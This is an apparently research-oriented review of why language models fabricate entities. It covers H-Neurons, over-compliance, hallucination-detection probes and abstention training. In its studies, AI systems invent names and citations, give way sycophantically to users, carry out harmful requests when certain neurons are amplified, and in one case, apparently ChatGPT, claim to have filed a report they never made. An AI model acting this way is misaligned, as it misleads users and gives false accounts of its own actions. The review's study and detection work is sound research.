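Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so other researchers have mostly used these methods on open models. In a joint review by several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers have used attribution graphs to reproduce many of the original findings in models such as Gemma 2 2B, including a two-step computation from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The review's examples don't include the default to decline. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also point out that each graph explains a single prompt, so identifying a general mechanism requires comparing many graphs.

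Some models may have the opposite default. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, and it declined 147, all about things after its training cutoff. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it failed to answer about two thirds of them correctly. Kazei also looked for a distinct feature behind the wrong answers and didn't find one. The results suggest that this model tries to answer by default and declines only when something, such as a recent year in the question, triggers a refusal.

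Answers alone can't always show which default a model has. Brzezinka asked Gemma-4-12B about each athlete five times. It declined all five times for 24 of the 42 fabricated athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure real ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. A model that declines by default unless it recognizes the name would produce this pattern, but so would a model that answers by default unless the name is unfamiliar. Only changing the model's internal activity could distinguish the two.

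Che and Li tested the familiarity directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made unknown names look more familiar at an early layer, which reduced abstention. They then restored the original unfamiliarity signal at a later layer to see whether the early change had worked by altering that signal. Restoring it reversed only 9% of the effect in Gemma and 26% in Llama, so most of the effect probably took other routes, though later layers may also have compensated for the changes.

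Che and Li got a much stronger result when they ran this test on 147 features that help Pythia-70M, a very small model, match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Restoring these features reversed 88% of the effect. The groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku also contain several features, so they might account for more of the decision than a single direction does. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't report a test with values from ordinary prompts.

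## Neurons that predict fabrication

To find features, researchers have to train a second network on a model's internal vectors, but they can study its *neurons*, the smallest units that compute anything, directly. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) were able to predict whether an answer was false from fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. They proposed that these neurons push the model to satisfy a request even when it has no true answer to give.

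### How much one neuron adds

Every layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network as well as attention heads. The network expands the residual-stream vector into a longer list of numbers, then compresses it again. Each number in that list is the activation of one neuron. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers, or 348,160 in total.

A neuron with a high activation may still have little effect, because the weights that carry its output onwards may be small. Gao and colleagues therefore used a measure called CETT, which compares one neuron's output with the output of its whole layer:

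$$z_t=\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x_t)\odot W_{\text{up}}x_t,\qquad h_t=W_{\text{down}}z_t,\qquad \mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert_2}{\lVert h_t\rVert_2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward network at token $t$, $z_t$ is the list of activations and $h_t$ is the output. The vector $h_t^{(j)}$ is what the output would be if only neuron $j$ were active. A score of 0.02 means this vector is 2% as long as the full output.

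To get clear examples of true and false answers, the researchers asked each model every trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, such as a person's name. The researchers averaged each neuron's score over those words, and separately over the rest of the response.

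They trained a classifier to pick out the answer words of false responses ($y=1$) from everything else ($y=0$), by minimising

$$-\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\log p_i\;-\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}\log(1-p_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to example $i$ being the answer words of a false response. It works out $p_i$ from a weighted sum of the neurons' average scores, in which neuron $j$ has the weight $\theta_j$. The last term penalises every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the "H-Neurons" (the H is for hallucination). They make up between one in 100,000 and about one in 2,900 of a model's neurons. In Gemma 3 4B that is about 35.

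### From trivia to a made-up medicine

All the training questions had real answers, so a model that got one wrong had usually made an attribute error. To test whether the same neurons could also be used to detect invented entities, Gao and colleagues asked questions such as who manufactures the medicine "volor pri octacap", which doesn't exist. They compared the H-Neuron classifier with one trained in the same way on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of responses each classifier labelled correctly.

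| Model | Trivia, H-Neurons | Nonexistent things, H-Neurons | Nonexistent things, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 96.7 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |

In four of the six models, the classifier did better on questions about nonexistent things than on the trivia it was trained on. This is a little suspicious because the only truthful response to the question about volor pri octacap is some form of abstention, so the classifier may have needed only to distinguish an apology from the name of a drug company. In Mistral 7B, a classifier using random neurons did this 80.9% of the time, which suggests that the two kinds of response differ throughout the network.

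H-Neurons clearly failed only in Llama 3.1 8B, where they did worse than random neurons. The model does have a signal of unfamiliarity, because Che and Li could make it abstain on familiar names by copying in a direction computed from unfamiliar ones. The classifier's cut-off may partly explain the failure. A classifier can rank responses correctly and still mislabel most of them if all the scores shift up or down on a new kind of question. Gao and colleagues reported only accuracy here, which depends on the cut-off.

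They switched to AUROC, which has no cut-off, when they applied the classifiers to the base versions of the six models. The H-Neurons still predicted false answers well above chance, and post-training had changed them less than most other neurons. Their link to false answers therefore seems to come from pretraining, as Kalai's statistical account would suggest.

### Answering because someone asked

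Gao and colleagues suggest that a model fabricates because of *over-compliance*, a general tendency to satisfy the user's request even when the response is false or unsafe. Someone who asks for the maker of a medicine expects a company's name, and the model provides one even if it has to invent it.

If H-Neurons produce this tendency, then changing them should also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with recalling facts. The researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 (off) and 3 (tripled) and measured four kinds of compliance. They counted how often the model

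- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers,
- followed a passage containing false information,
- dropped a correct answer when the user said "I don't think that's right" (a form of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they seem to want to hear),
- carried out a harmful request that it should have refused.

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four tests, more steeply in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. It didn't always rise smoothly; in Gemma 3 4B, sycophancy increased and then fell.

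The second test is weaker evidence than it looks because its standard scoring marks an answer as correct if it follows the passage, and an assistant summarising a document should follow the document. Gao and colleagues also didn't report a control with random neurons for any of the four tests, so the results alone can't rule out that tripling any few dozen neurons makes a model more compliant.

*Week 2*, a progress report on a personal project page from March 2026, includes that control, using random neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 made the model follow misleading passages 6.3 percentage points more often and accept false premises 4.8 points more often, while changing random neurons had almost no effect on either. The 6.3-point increase came from a minority of the questions, since the model gave the same kind of response to 862 of the 1,000 at every setting. Gao and colleagues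 had cut responses off at 256 tokens. When the model could finish its responses, the effect on harmful requests was no longer distinguishable from zero.

There is reasonable evidence, from one small model, that these neurons in particular make it slightly more willing to go along with a prompt. But the same project found a problem with using them for detection: when their activity was averaged over whole responses, 36 of its 38 H-Neurons tracked the length of a response more closely than its truth. Averaging over only the answer words should reduce this problem, but it isn't obvious which words of an abstention are the answer.

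### Over-compliance or failed recognition?

Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model fabricates because a name seems familiar, and this suppresses the default to decline. Over-compliance doesn't require mistaking the name for a familiar one. The model could register "Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office" as unfamiliar and still explain how to appeal to it because the user asked.

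If recognition is the problem, fabrication should vary with the name even when the question stays the same, whereas if compliance is the problem, it should vary with the question even when the name stays the same. The second pattern certainly occurs, since the models that Jung and Gonen tested accepted made-up things about twice as often when asked what those things meant as when asked whether they existed. When Dasu and colleagues gave models programming requests, some models voiced a doubt and then wrote the code anyway, which also fits the compliance account.

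A general tendency to please users doesn't explain why the models in Jung and Gonen's test described made-up things more readily than they gave dates for them, since a user who asks for a date wants an answer just as much. The plausibility of the available answers must also matter, and so must the name, because models fabricated somewhat more when it closely resembled a real one.

Both accounts can be true at once. In the made-up arithmetic for Claude's circuit, an unfamiliar name left a "can't answer" feature with an input of 5. A strongly worded request that subtracted 6 would switch the feature off even if the name didn't look familiar. A weaker request that subtracted 3 would need a familiar word or two in the name to subtract the other 2. On this view, "Austin" and "Benefits" would only have to make the name look partly familiar, because the request would also suppress the feature. Researchers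 haven't shown that H-Neurons feed into such a circuit, and the two lines of work used different models.

One advantage of over-compliance as an explanation is that it can explain names the model introduces itself. When Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to report his conversation to OpenAI, his request contained no unfamiliar name for it to misjudge. ChatGPT couldn't make the report, but it described doing so.

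It is less clear whether models have one general tendency to comply. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three kinds of sycophancy that produced such similar text that a classifier could identify the kind only 57.8% of the time. But inside the model, the three were perfectly separable from layer 14 onwards and relied on different attention heads. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares giving in to users on facts with giving in on opinions, and reports that the two look more alike inside Gemma 3 12B than inside Llama 3.1 8B. If sycophancy alone takes several forms, one small set of neurons is unlikely to control sycophancy, fabrication and harmful compliance in every model.

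### Which neurons?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used the same trivia collection (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open).

Detection replicated in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers, each using fewer than ten neurons, reached an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on search questions. MedGemma's scores were a little lower, but the three question types ranked in the same order.

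The particular neurons mattered much less. Of the 22 that the classifiers selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. This is a known weakness of the penalty on nonzero weights. If two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty is larger for keeping both than for keeping one, so the classifier drops one of them more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, they got a partly different set each time. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection stayed at the top.

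No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Trivia and biomedicine shared four, trivia and search questions shared one, and biomedicine and search questions shared none. Even so, the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. The simplest explanation is that many neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, and each classifier uses only a few of them. If so, the selected neurons may predict fabrication well without causing it.

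In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in medical models. A classifier using 500 random neurons from a suitable layer detected wrong answers almost exactly as well as one using the best selection, with AUROCs of 0.807 and 0.808 in BioMistral 7B. Careful selection helped only when the classifier used fewer than about 50 neurons.

Transfer between subjects can also be much worse than Cavus found. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) measured an average AUROC of 0.783 within a task and 0.563 between tasks, across six kinds of task. But these included judging the tone of financial news and spotting insecure code, where a wrong label has little in common with an invented office.

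### Switching the neurons off

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons affect the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The last column is their baseline, which used random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
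| MedGemma 4B, biomedicine | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Switching the H-Neurons off lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in one case and 0.9 in the other. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirmation that these neurons have a larger causal effect than random ones.

The results support a weaker claim. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy on trivia by 1.4 points, more than half the drop from switching off the H-Neurons. On biomedicine, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as the one from switching off the H-Neurons. The paper reports significance tests comparing the H-Neurons with the unchanged model, but not with the random neurons. Doubling the H-Neurons also lowered accuracy in both models, so changing these neurons seems more likely to damage the model mildly than to control how much it fabricates.

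Another difficulty is that switching these neurons off lowered accuracy, when it might be expected to raise it if they cause false answers. The over-compliance account could still be right, because the marking counted every refusal as incorrect. A less compliant model would lose points if it declined questions it could have answered, and would gain none for declining questions it would have got wrong. But Cavus and colleagues didn't report refusals separately or check whether the change had harmed the model's general ability, so we can't tell from the table whether the model became more cautious or less capable.

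Other attempts to change factual accuracy had almost no effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the H-Neurons for a task, the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Vankadaru and colleagues changed the output slightly more with selected neurons than with random ones, but that difference could also be zero. The scaling experiment measured compliance rather than accuracy, so these results don't contradict it. Gao and colleagues had also tuned their selection so that switching the neurons off would lower trivia scores as little as possible.

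Cavus and colleagues didn't ask about nonexistent entities, so their replication doesn't cover the 96.7% and 95.9% results. Gao and colleagues didn't report how models answer questions like the one about volor pri octacap when the neurons are off. Testing that would be the most direct test of the over-compliance account, provided the experiment also counted refusals to answer questions about real medicines.

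### Neurons behind fake citations

The best evidence that changing neurons can reduce fabrication comes from work on references to academic papers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B for papers on computer science topics and checked each title, author list, year, venue and identifier separately. A wrong year is an attribute error, whereas a title that matches no known paper usually means the paper is an invented entity.

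They selected neurons with the same CETT measure, but kept only those that the classifier chose in most of 20 resamples, which should reduce the arbitrariness that Cavus found. Switching off the 224 neurons they linked to false titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%.

Each condition had only about 100 references, so the improvement is six or seven titles. The drop with random neurons is also strangely large for so few neurons out of 1.77 million, so the comparison seems noisier than it looks from the percentages. Across the five fields combined, the advantage over random neurons narrowly missed statistical significance.

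Chen and colleagues also trained a probe for each field. Each probe separated correct from false entries in its own field with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but did little better than chance on any other field. For example, a probe trained to detect wrong years was almost useless for detecting made-up titles. The trivia questions used to identify the H-Neurons also produced mostly attribute errors, so a detector for invented agencies may need invented agencies among its training examples.

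## Detecting invented names as they are written

The H-Neuron classifiers were trained on trivia answers, each of which gave one requested fact. An answer about how to appeal against an overpayment notice may run to several paragraphs and include real offices and laws, and perhaps one invented helpline. The user's question didn't name the helpline, so a detector has to find the name in the model's own text, preferably before the model adds invented details such as opening hours.

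Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that scores every token while a language model is writing. The detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal vectors. It looks for false names, dates, numbers and citations because these have a clear beginning and end, whereas a detector that judges whole claims usually has to wait for the sentence to finish.

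### Checking names against the web

The researchers needed long answers in which they knew which names were false. They had models write about thousands of specialised topics, notable people, research fields with references, and landmark court cases. Each prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible, a request few people would make when asking about a benefits office. The researchers used only landmark court cases because the models often declined to write about less famous ones, which left little to label.

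Claude Sonnet 4 then checked each answer with a web search tool. It copied out the names, dates, numbers and citations, searched for evidence, and labelled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two groups as hallucinated. A real small-town office that hardly appears online could therefore be counted as hallucinated, like the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office.

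Real names in false claims also count as hallucinated, because the instructions to Claude define a name as correct only if it exists and fits the sentence. One labelled passage is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the passage is false if the person joined in another year or never joined. The labels therefore cover both invented entities and false claims about real ones, and none of the published scores separates the two.

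The labels are also noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged names. Claude sometimes reported claims that weren't in the answer, so the researchers discarded any label whose text they couldn't match to the answer.

### From tokens to a whole name

The simplest version of the probe computes one weighted sum per token:

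$$p_i=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i+b)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the model's internal vector at token $i$, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated name.

The score of a whole name $s$ is the highest score among its tokens, $\max_{i\in s}p_i$. Suppose the probe gives "Austin" 0.05, "Benefits" 0.1, "Reconciliation" 0.7 and "Office" 0.4. The name scores 0.7. Because later tokens cannot lower this maximum, software with a threshold of 0.5 could stop the model at "Reconciliation", before it gives an address.

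Training has to allow for the fact that most tokens in a false passage may be harmless. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\bigr)$$

BCE is $-\log p$ when the label $y$ is 1 (hallucinated) and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. The first sum applies this loss to every token separately, and $w_i$ gives tokens inside a labelled name ten times the weight of others. The second sum applies it only to the highest-scoring token in each name. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then shifts toward the highest-scoring token in each name.

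A stronger version also trains *adapters*, small additions to the model's weights that can change what it writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, unrestrained adapters lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. When training penalized changes to the model's output probabilities, the score was 71.2% and the probe was almost as accurate.

### Better than measuring uncertainty

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Perplexity is high when the model gives a low probability to the token it writes, and entropy is high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about meaning. To calculate it for each name in a long answer, the researchers had the model write ten alternative continuations from just before the name, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how evenly the continuations were spread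 over the groups.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The middle column gives the percentage of hallucinated names that each method catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones.

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Caught, long answers | AUROC, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39 | 0.81 |
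| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72 | 0.98 |

Uncertainty is probably a poorer sign of invention in long answers, because there are many true ways to continue. A model about to name an office in Texas could correctly name any of several, so ten sampled continuations may differ even if all are true. Disagreement is more suspicious on a trivia question, which has one right answer.

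Asking the model directly didn't work well either. When the researchers quoted a sentence from a long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

### What a flag is worth

Whether a detector that catches 72% of hallucinated names at a 10% false-alarm rate is ready for use depends on how many names are false. In an answer with 40 names, ten of them false, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag three. If only two of the 40 were false, it would catch one or two and wrongly flag about four, so most of its warnings would be mistaken. With stronger models that make fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's warnings would be mistaken.

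The false-alarm rate also leaves out ordinary words, because the researchers scored only passages that Claude had already marked. In a real conversation, nobody marks the names. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes as a training reward, with a separate probe to identify which tokens belong to the same entity. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), probes score lower when locating errors token by token than when judging a whole response.

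Obeso and colleagues also tried acting on the warnings. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, they made Llama 3.3 70B abstain whenever any token scored above 0.5. The model then attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and got 50.4% of its attempts right instead of 27.9%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9.5%, but correct answers also fell, from about 21% to 10%. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the model's score rose from about −34 points per 100 questions to almost zero, which is what it would have scored by never answering. Obeso and colleagues consider the method impractical for now because it loses so many correct answers.

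### Other tasks and other models

Probes trained only on long answers did nearly as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. But on long answers, probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than those trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. This is a concern for the many earlier detectors that researchers developed on short questions, because unrequested names mostly appear in longer text.

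The probes also separated correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, although their training data contained no mathematics. The AUROC was 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B with adapters. The probes evidently respond to more than unfamiliar names, but in mathematics they may partly be detecting that a problem is hard.

More surprisingly, a probe in one model could detect invented names in text that another model had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text by the probe's own model. A probe in Llama that reads an answer by Mistral can use only the text and what Llama has learned about the world, not what happened inside Mistral as it wrote. Much of the signal must therefore be something that any model with broad knowledge would represent when it reads the name, rather than a trace specific to the model that invented it. Probes in larger models did better, but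 every probe did worse on larger models' answers, possibly because these contained true facts that the smaller models hadn't learned.

### Later detectors

A weighted sum can miss patterns that depend on combinations of numbers, so Liang and Wang (2025) replaced it with a small neural network trained on the same kind of labels in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*. On long answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of hallucinated tokens caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%.

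The gain on trivia was much larger, from 17% to 69%, but there are reasons to distrust these figures. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.31 on trivia, far worse than chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues got 0.84 to 0.94 using entropy. The accuracy column also matches the AUROC column to four decimal places in all eight rows, although the two measure different things.

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed the probe's input by using sparse autoencoders to convert the vectors of Gemma 2 9B into features. They found the layers in which false answers moved furthest from the average true answer, then chose 100 features that pushed the model towards a wrong token and away from the correct one. A classifier using only these features had an AUROC of 0.93 on new questions from the set it was trained on and 0.80 on trivia. The best earlier method they tested had 0.84 and 0.79, so most of the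 advantage disappeared on trivia.

HalluSAE scores a whole answer, so it can't show which name is wrong. The features it found also mostly involve mix-ups between real things. One was active when the model gave the year 1993 regardless of the question, and another when it confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. Choosing features this way requires a correct token to compare with the wrong one, and there is no correct name to use for a question about the Reconciliation Office's director.

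Better benchmarks might show which detector is best, but only if their labels are reliable. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) treats labels from large models such as GPT-5 as the correct answers. A high score therefore shows agreement with those models, which may themselves mislabel a plausible invented name as real.

### Recall or truth?

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Chi Seng Cheang and three colleagues argue that the internal vectors these detectors read mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. A false answer that comes from strong associations looks the same inside the model as a correct one.

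If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, for example, it has a good reason to connect the two, since he built his career there. He was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an *associated hallucination*. If a model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing, this is an *unassociated hallucination*. (The paper contrasts the Obama error with the supposedly correct statement that he studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere, so people evidently make associated errors too.)

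To separate the two kinds, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer read anything from it, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

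where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the block, and $D$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if the block changes nothing. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For those with the most, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. Associated hallucinations are therefore more common in answers about well-known people, where users are least likely to suspect an error.

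The researchers then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
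| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The page views contain no information about the answer, yet they detect unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes do. A probe could therefore score highly just by detecting how much the model has learned about the person.

The same overlap appeared when the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. The model refused 82% of new questions of this kind, but it refused questions that had led to associated hallucinations about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

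The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that probes can't detect truth at all. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low to be useful but clearly above chance. The dividing line is also somewhat arbitrary, because it is the average for correct answers, and some correct answers must fall below it. Cheang and colleagues tested only short prompts about people. Obeso's probes judged names in long answers, and they also judged solutions to mathematics problems, where there is no person to recognise.

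The two sets of results are compatible if most of the errors in Obeso's long answers were unassociated, as they were in Cheang's data. Nobody has sorted Obeso's labels into associated and unassociated errors. Doing so would show whether many of the 72% of hallucinated names that the best probe caught were associated, or whether associated names make up most of the 28% it missed.

### A nonsense name and a plausible one

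Neither study tested invented agencies, so applying the distinction to them is an inference. "Volor pri octacap", the fictitious medicine from the H-Neuron tests, probably has few useful associations. If a model names a drug company as its manufacturer, that answer comes mainly from the word "manufacturer" and the form of the question. Blocking attention to the medicine's name would barely change the answer, so the error would be unassociated and a probe should have a good chance of catching it.

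The Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office is different because each part of its name has strong associations. "Austin" makes Texas likely, and "Benefits" makes claims and appeals likely. If a model says the office is in Texas and hears appeals about overpayments, blocking attention to the name would probably change the answer substantially. The error would then count as associated under Cheang's test, and a probe might well mistake it for recall.

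One invented office could also produce both kinds of error. Its city and function can be inferred from its name, but its director and telephone number can't. A probe might therefore flag the telephone number but not the office itself. A user who saw that warning would probably look for the right number, even though the office doesn't exist.

However, the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 was active on "Turquoise Submarine", which is also made up of ordinary words, so a model may represent the Reconciliation Office's name as unfamiliar. Researchers could check this by running the attention-blocking test on the Reconciliation Office and on an office with a nonsense name, then comparing how well a probe detects errors about each.

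Detection is more complicated when a model supplies an office's name itself, because the name is then the answer. If someone asks who handles overpayment appeals in Austin, the question already contains most of the words the model needs to put a name together. An invented name that closely follows the question may be harder to detect than one the model produces from few cues.

### Correct answers that never reach the page

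Internal vectors sometimes contain more than a sign of recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models (1 to 8 billion parameters) 500 factual questions each. When a model chose the wrong first token, they checked whether they could still read the correct one from its middle layers. They counted a success only if the correct token outscored every one of up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same type.

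A trained probe succeeded in 27% to 31% of these failures. A control probe, trained with randomly chosen tokens as the "correct" ones, succeeded in only 10% to 15%. So in a minority of cases, the model's vectors contained usable evidence for the right answer even though the model chose another. But three different ways of reading the vectors agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures, so the share depends heavily on the method.

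Ruscio and Thompson also strengthened the correct token at the last step, to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the model start with the right token in 83% to 93% of the failures, but the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. (These figures come from a revised version. The first version processed the final vector incorrectly, and the researchers withdrew its conclusion that models fall into two groups.)

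This result qualifies Cheang's argument but doesn't refute it. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace may also contain evidence for Honolulu, but a detector would still have to work out which is true. Ruscio and Thompson could strengthen the right token only because they already knew the answer. When the prompt supplies an invented name, such as the Reconciliation Office, there is no correct opening date to recover. The approach is more promising when the model introduces the name itself. If a user asks who handles overpayment appeals, the correct answer is a real office, and the model may have had some evidence for it before writing an invented name.

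Kim and colleagues also divide hallucinations into types, but by how the model's answer changes with rephrasing. If the model answers correctly with some other wording or sampling setting, they call the error a *semantic illusion* rather than a confabulation. They retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal signals were best at detecting confabulations, and they detected confabulations better than semantic illusions.

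That fits Cheang's account fairly well, since missing knowledge should be easier to detect inside a model than misapplied knowledge. But the two divisions differ. A model that gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace under every wording would be making an associated error and confabulating. When a model mentions an invented office without being asked for one, the error could be either of Kim's types, depending on whether another wording produces the real office. Many such names would probably recur at least when the same question is repeated, as false package names often did.

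Kim and colleagues also found fewer confabulations when one of the instructions they tried allowed the model to say "I don't know". Confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, while errors with expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures exaggerate the benefit for someone who asks only once, because an error no longer counted as a confabulation if the model expressed doubt under any one of the wordings. Detectors based on uncertainty also missed more of the remaining confabulations, 50% compared with 34% before the models were allowed to admit ignorance.

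## Training models to say they do not recognise a name

An instruction that allows "I don't know", like the one Kim and colleagues used, helps only while it is in the prompt. Developers can instead train a model to abstain by changing the answers it imitates or the rewards it receives. Most published methods use questions about real things, so their success with invented names like the Austin Benefits Reconciliation Office depends on how well the training generalises and on which reply the model learns to give.

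### Three possible replies

If a user asks when the Reconciliation Office opened, a model could reply "I don't know", "I don't recognise that office" or "That office doesn't exist". PhantomBench counts all three as abstentions, but they make different claims and need different evidence.

"I don't know" means that the model lacks the date. To give this reply at the right time, the model needs a sign that any date it gave would be a guess, such as a low probability for every candidate date. The reply suits a real office whose opening date the model never learned. For the Reconciliation Office, it is true but misleading, because the user will probably assume a date exists and look for it elsewhere.

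The reply "I don't recognise that office" describes the model's own knowledge, so it is appropriate whether the office is invented or real but obscure. It also warns the user that the name may be wrong. To give this reply, a model needs an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, and researchers have found such signals in many models.

A model needs more than unfamiliarity with a name to say that an office doesn't exist, because most real local offices are unfamiliar to it too. It needs a complete list that omits the office, a source showing that the name was invented, or good reason to think that it would have learned about the thing if it were real, as with a supposed European capital. Wrongly saying that an office doesn't exist also does more harm than saying that the name is unfamiliar, because a claimant who believes it may miss the deadline for an appeal.

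### Training on the model's own gaps

In an early method called *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones to find out what it couldn't answer. They then *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example contained a question, the correct answer and a closing statement, which was "I am sure" if the model had originally answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't.

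The training questions were about real things, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 2,078 questions about made-up concepts, such as how long a creature called "Leogoteo" lives. Three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, trained with the method, refused 96% to 99% of these questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, without the closing statements, the same models refused 1% to 21%.

"Refused" overstates what the model does, because it writes an answer before saying that it is unsure. If a user asked for the Reconciliation Office's telephone number, the model could give one and then add that it is unsure. Dasu and colleagues counted similar replies to programming requests as failures.

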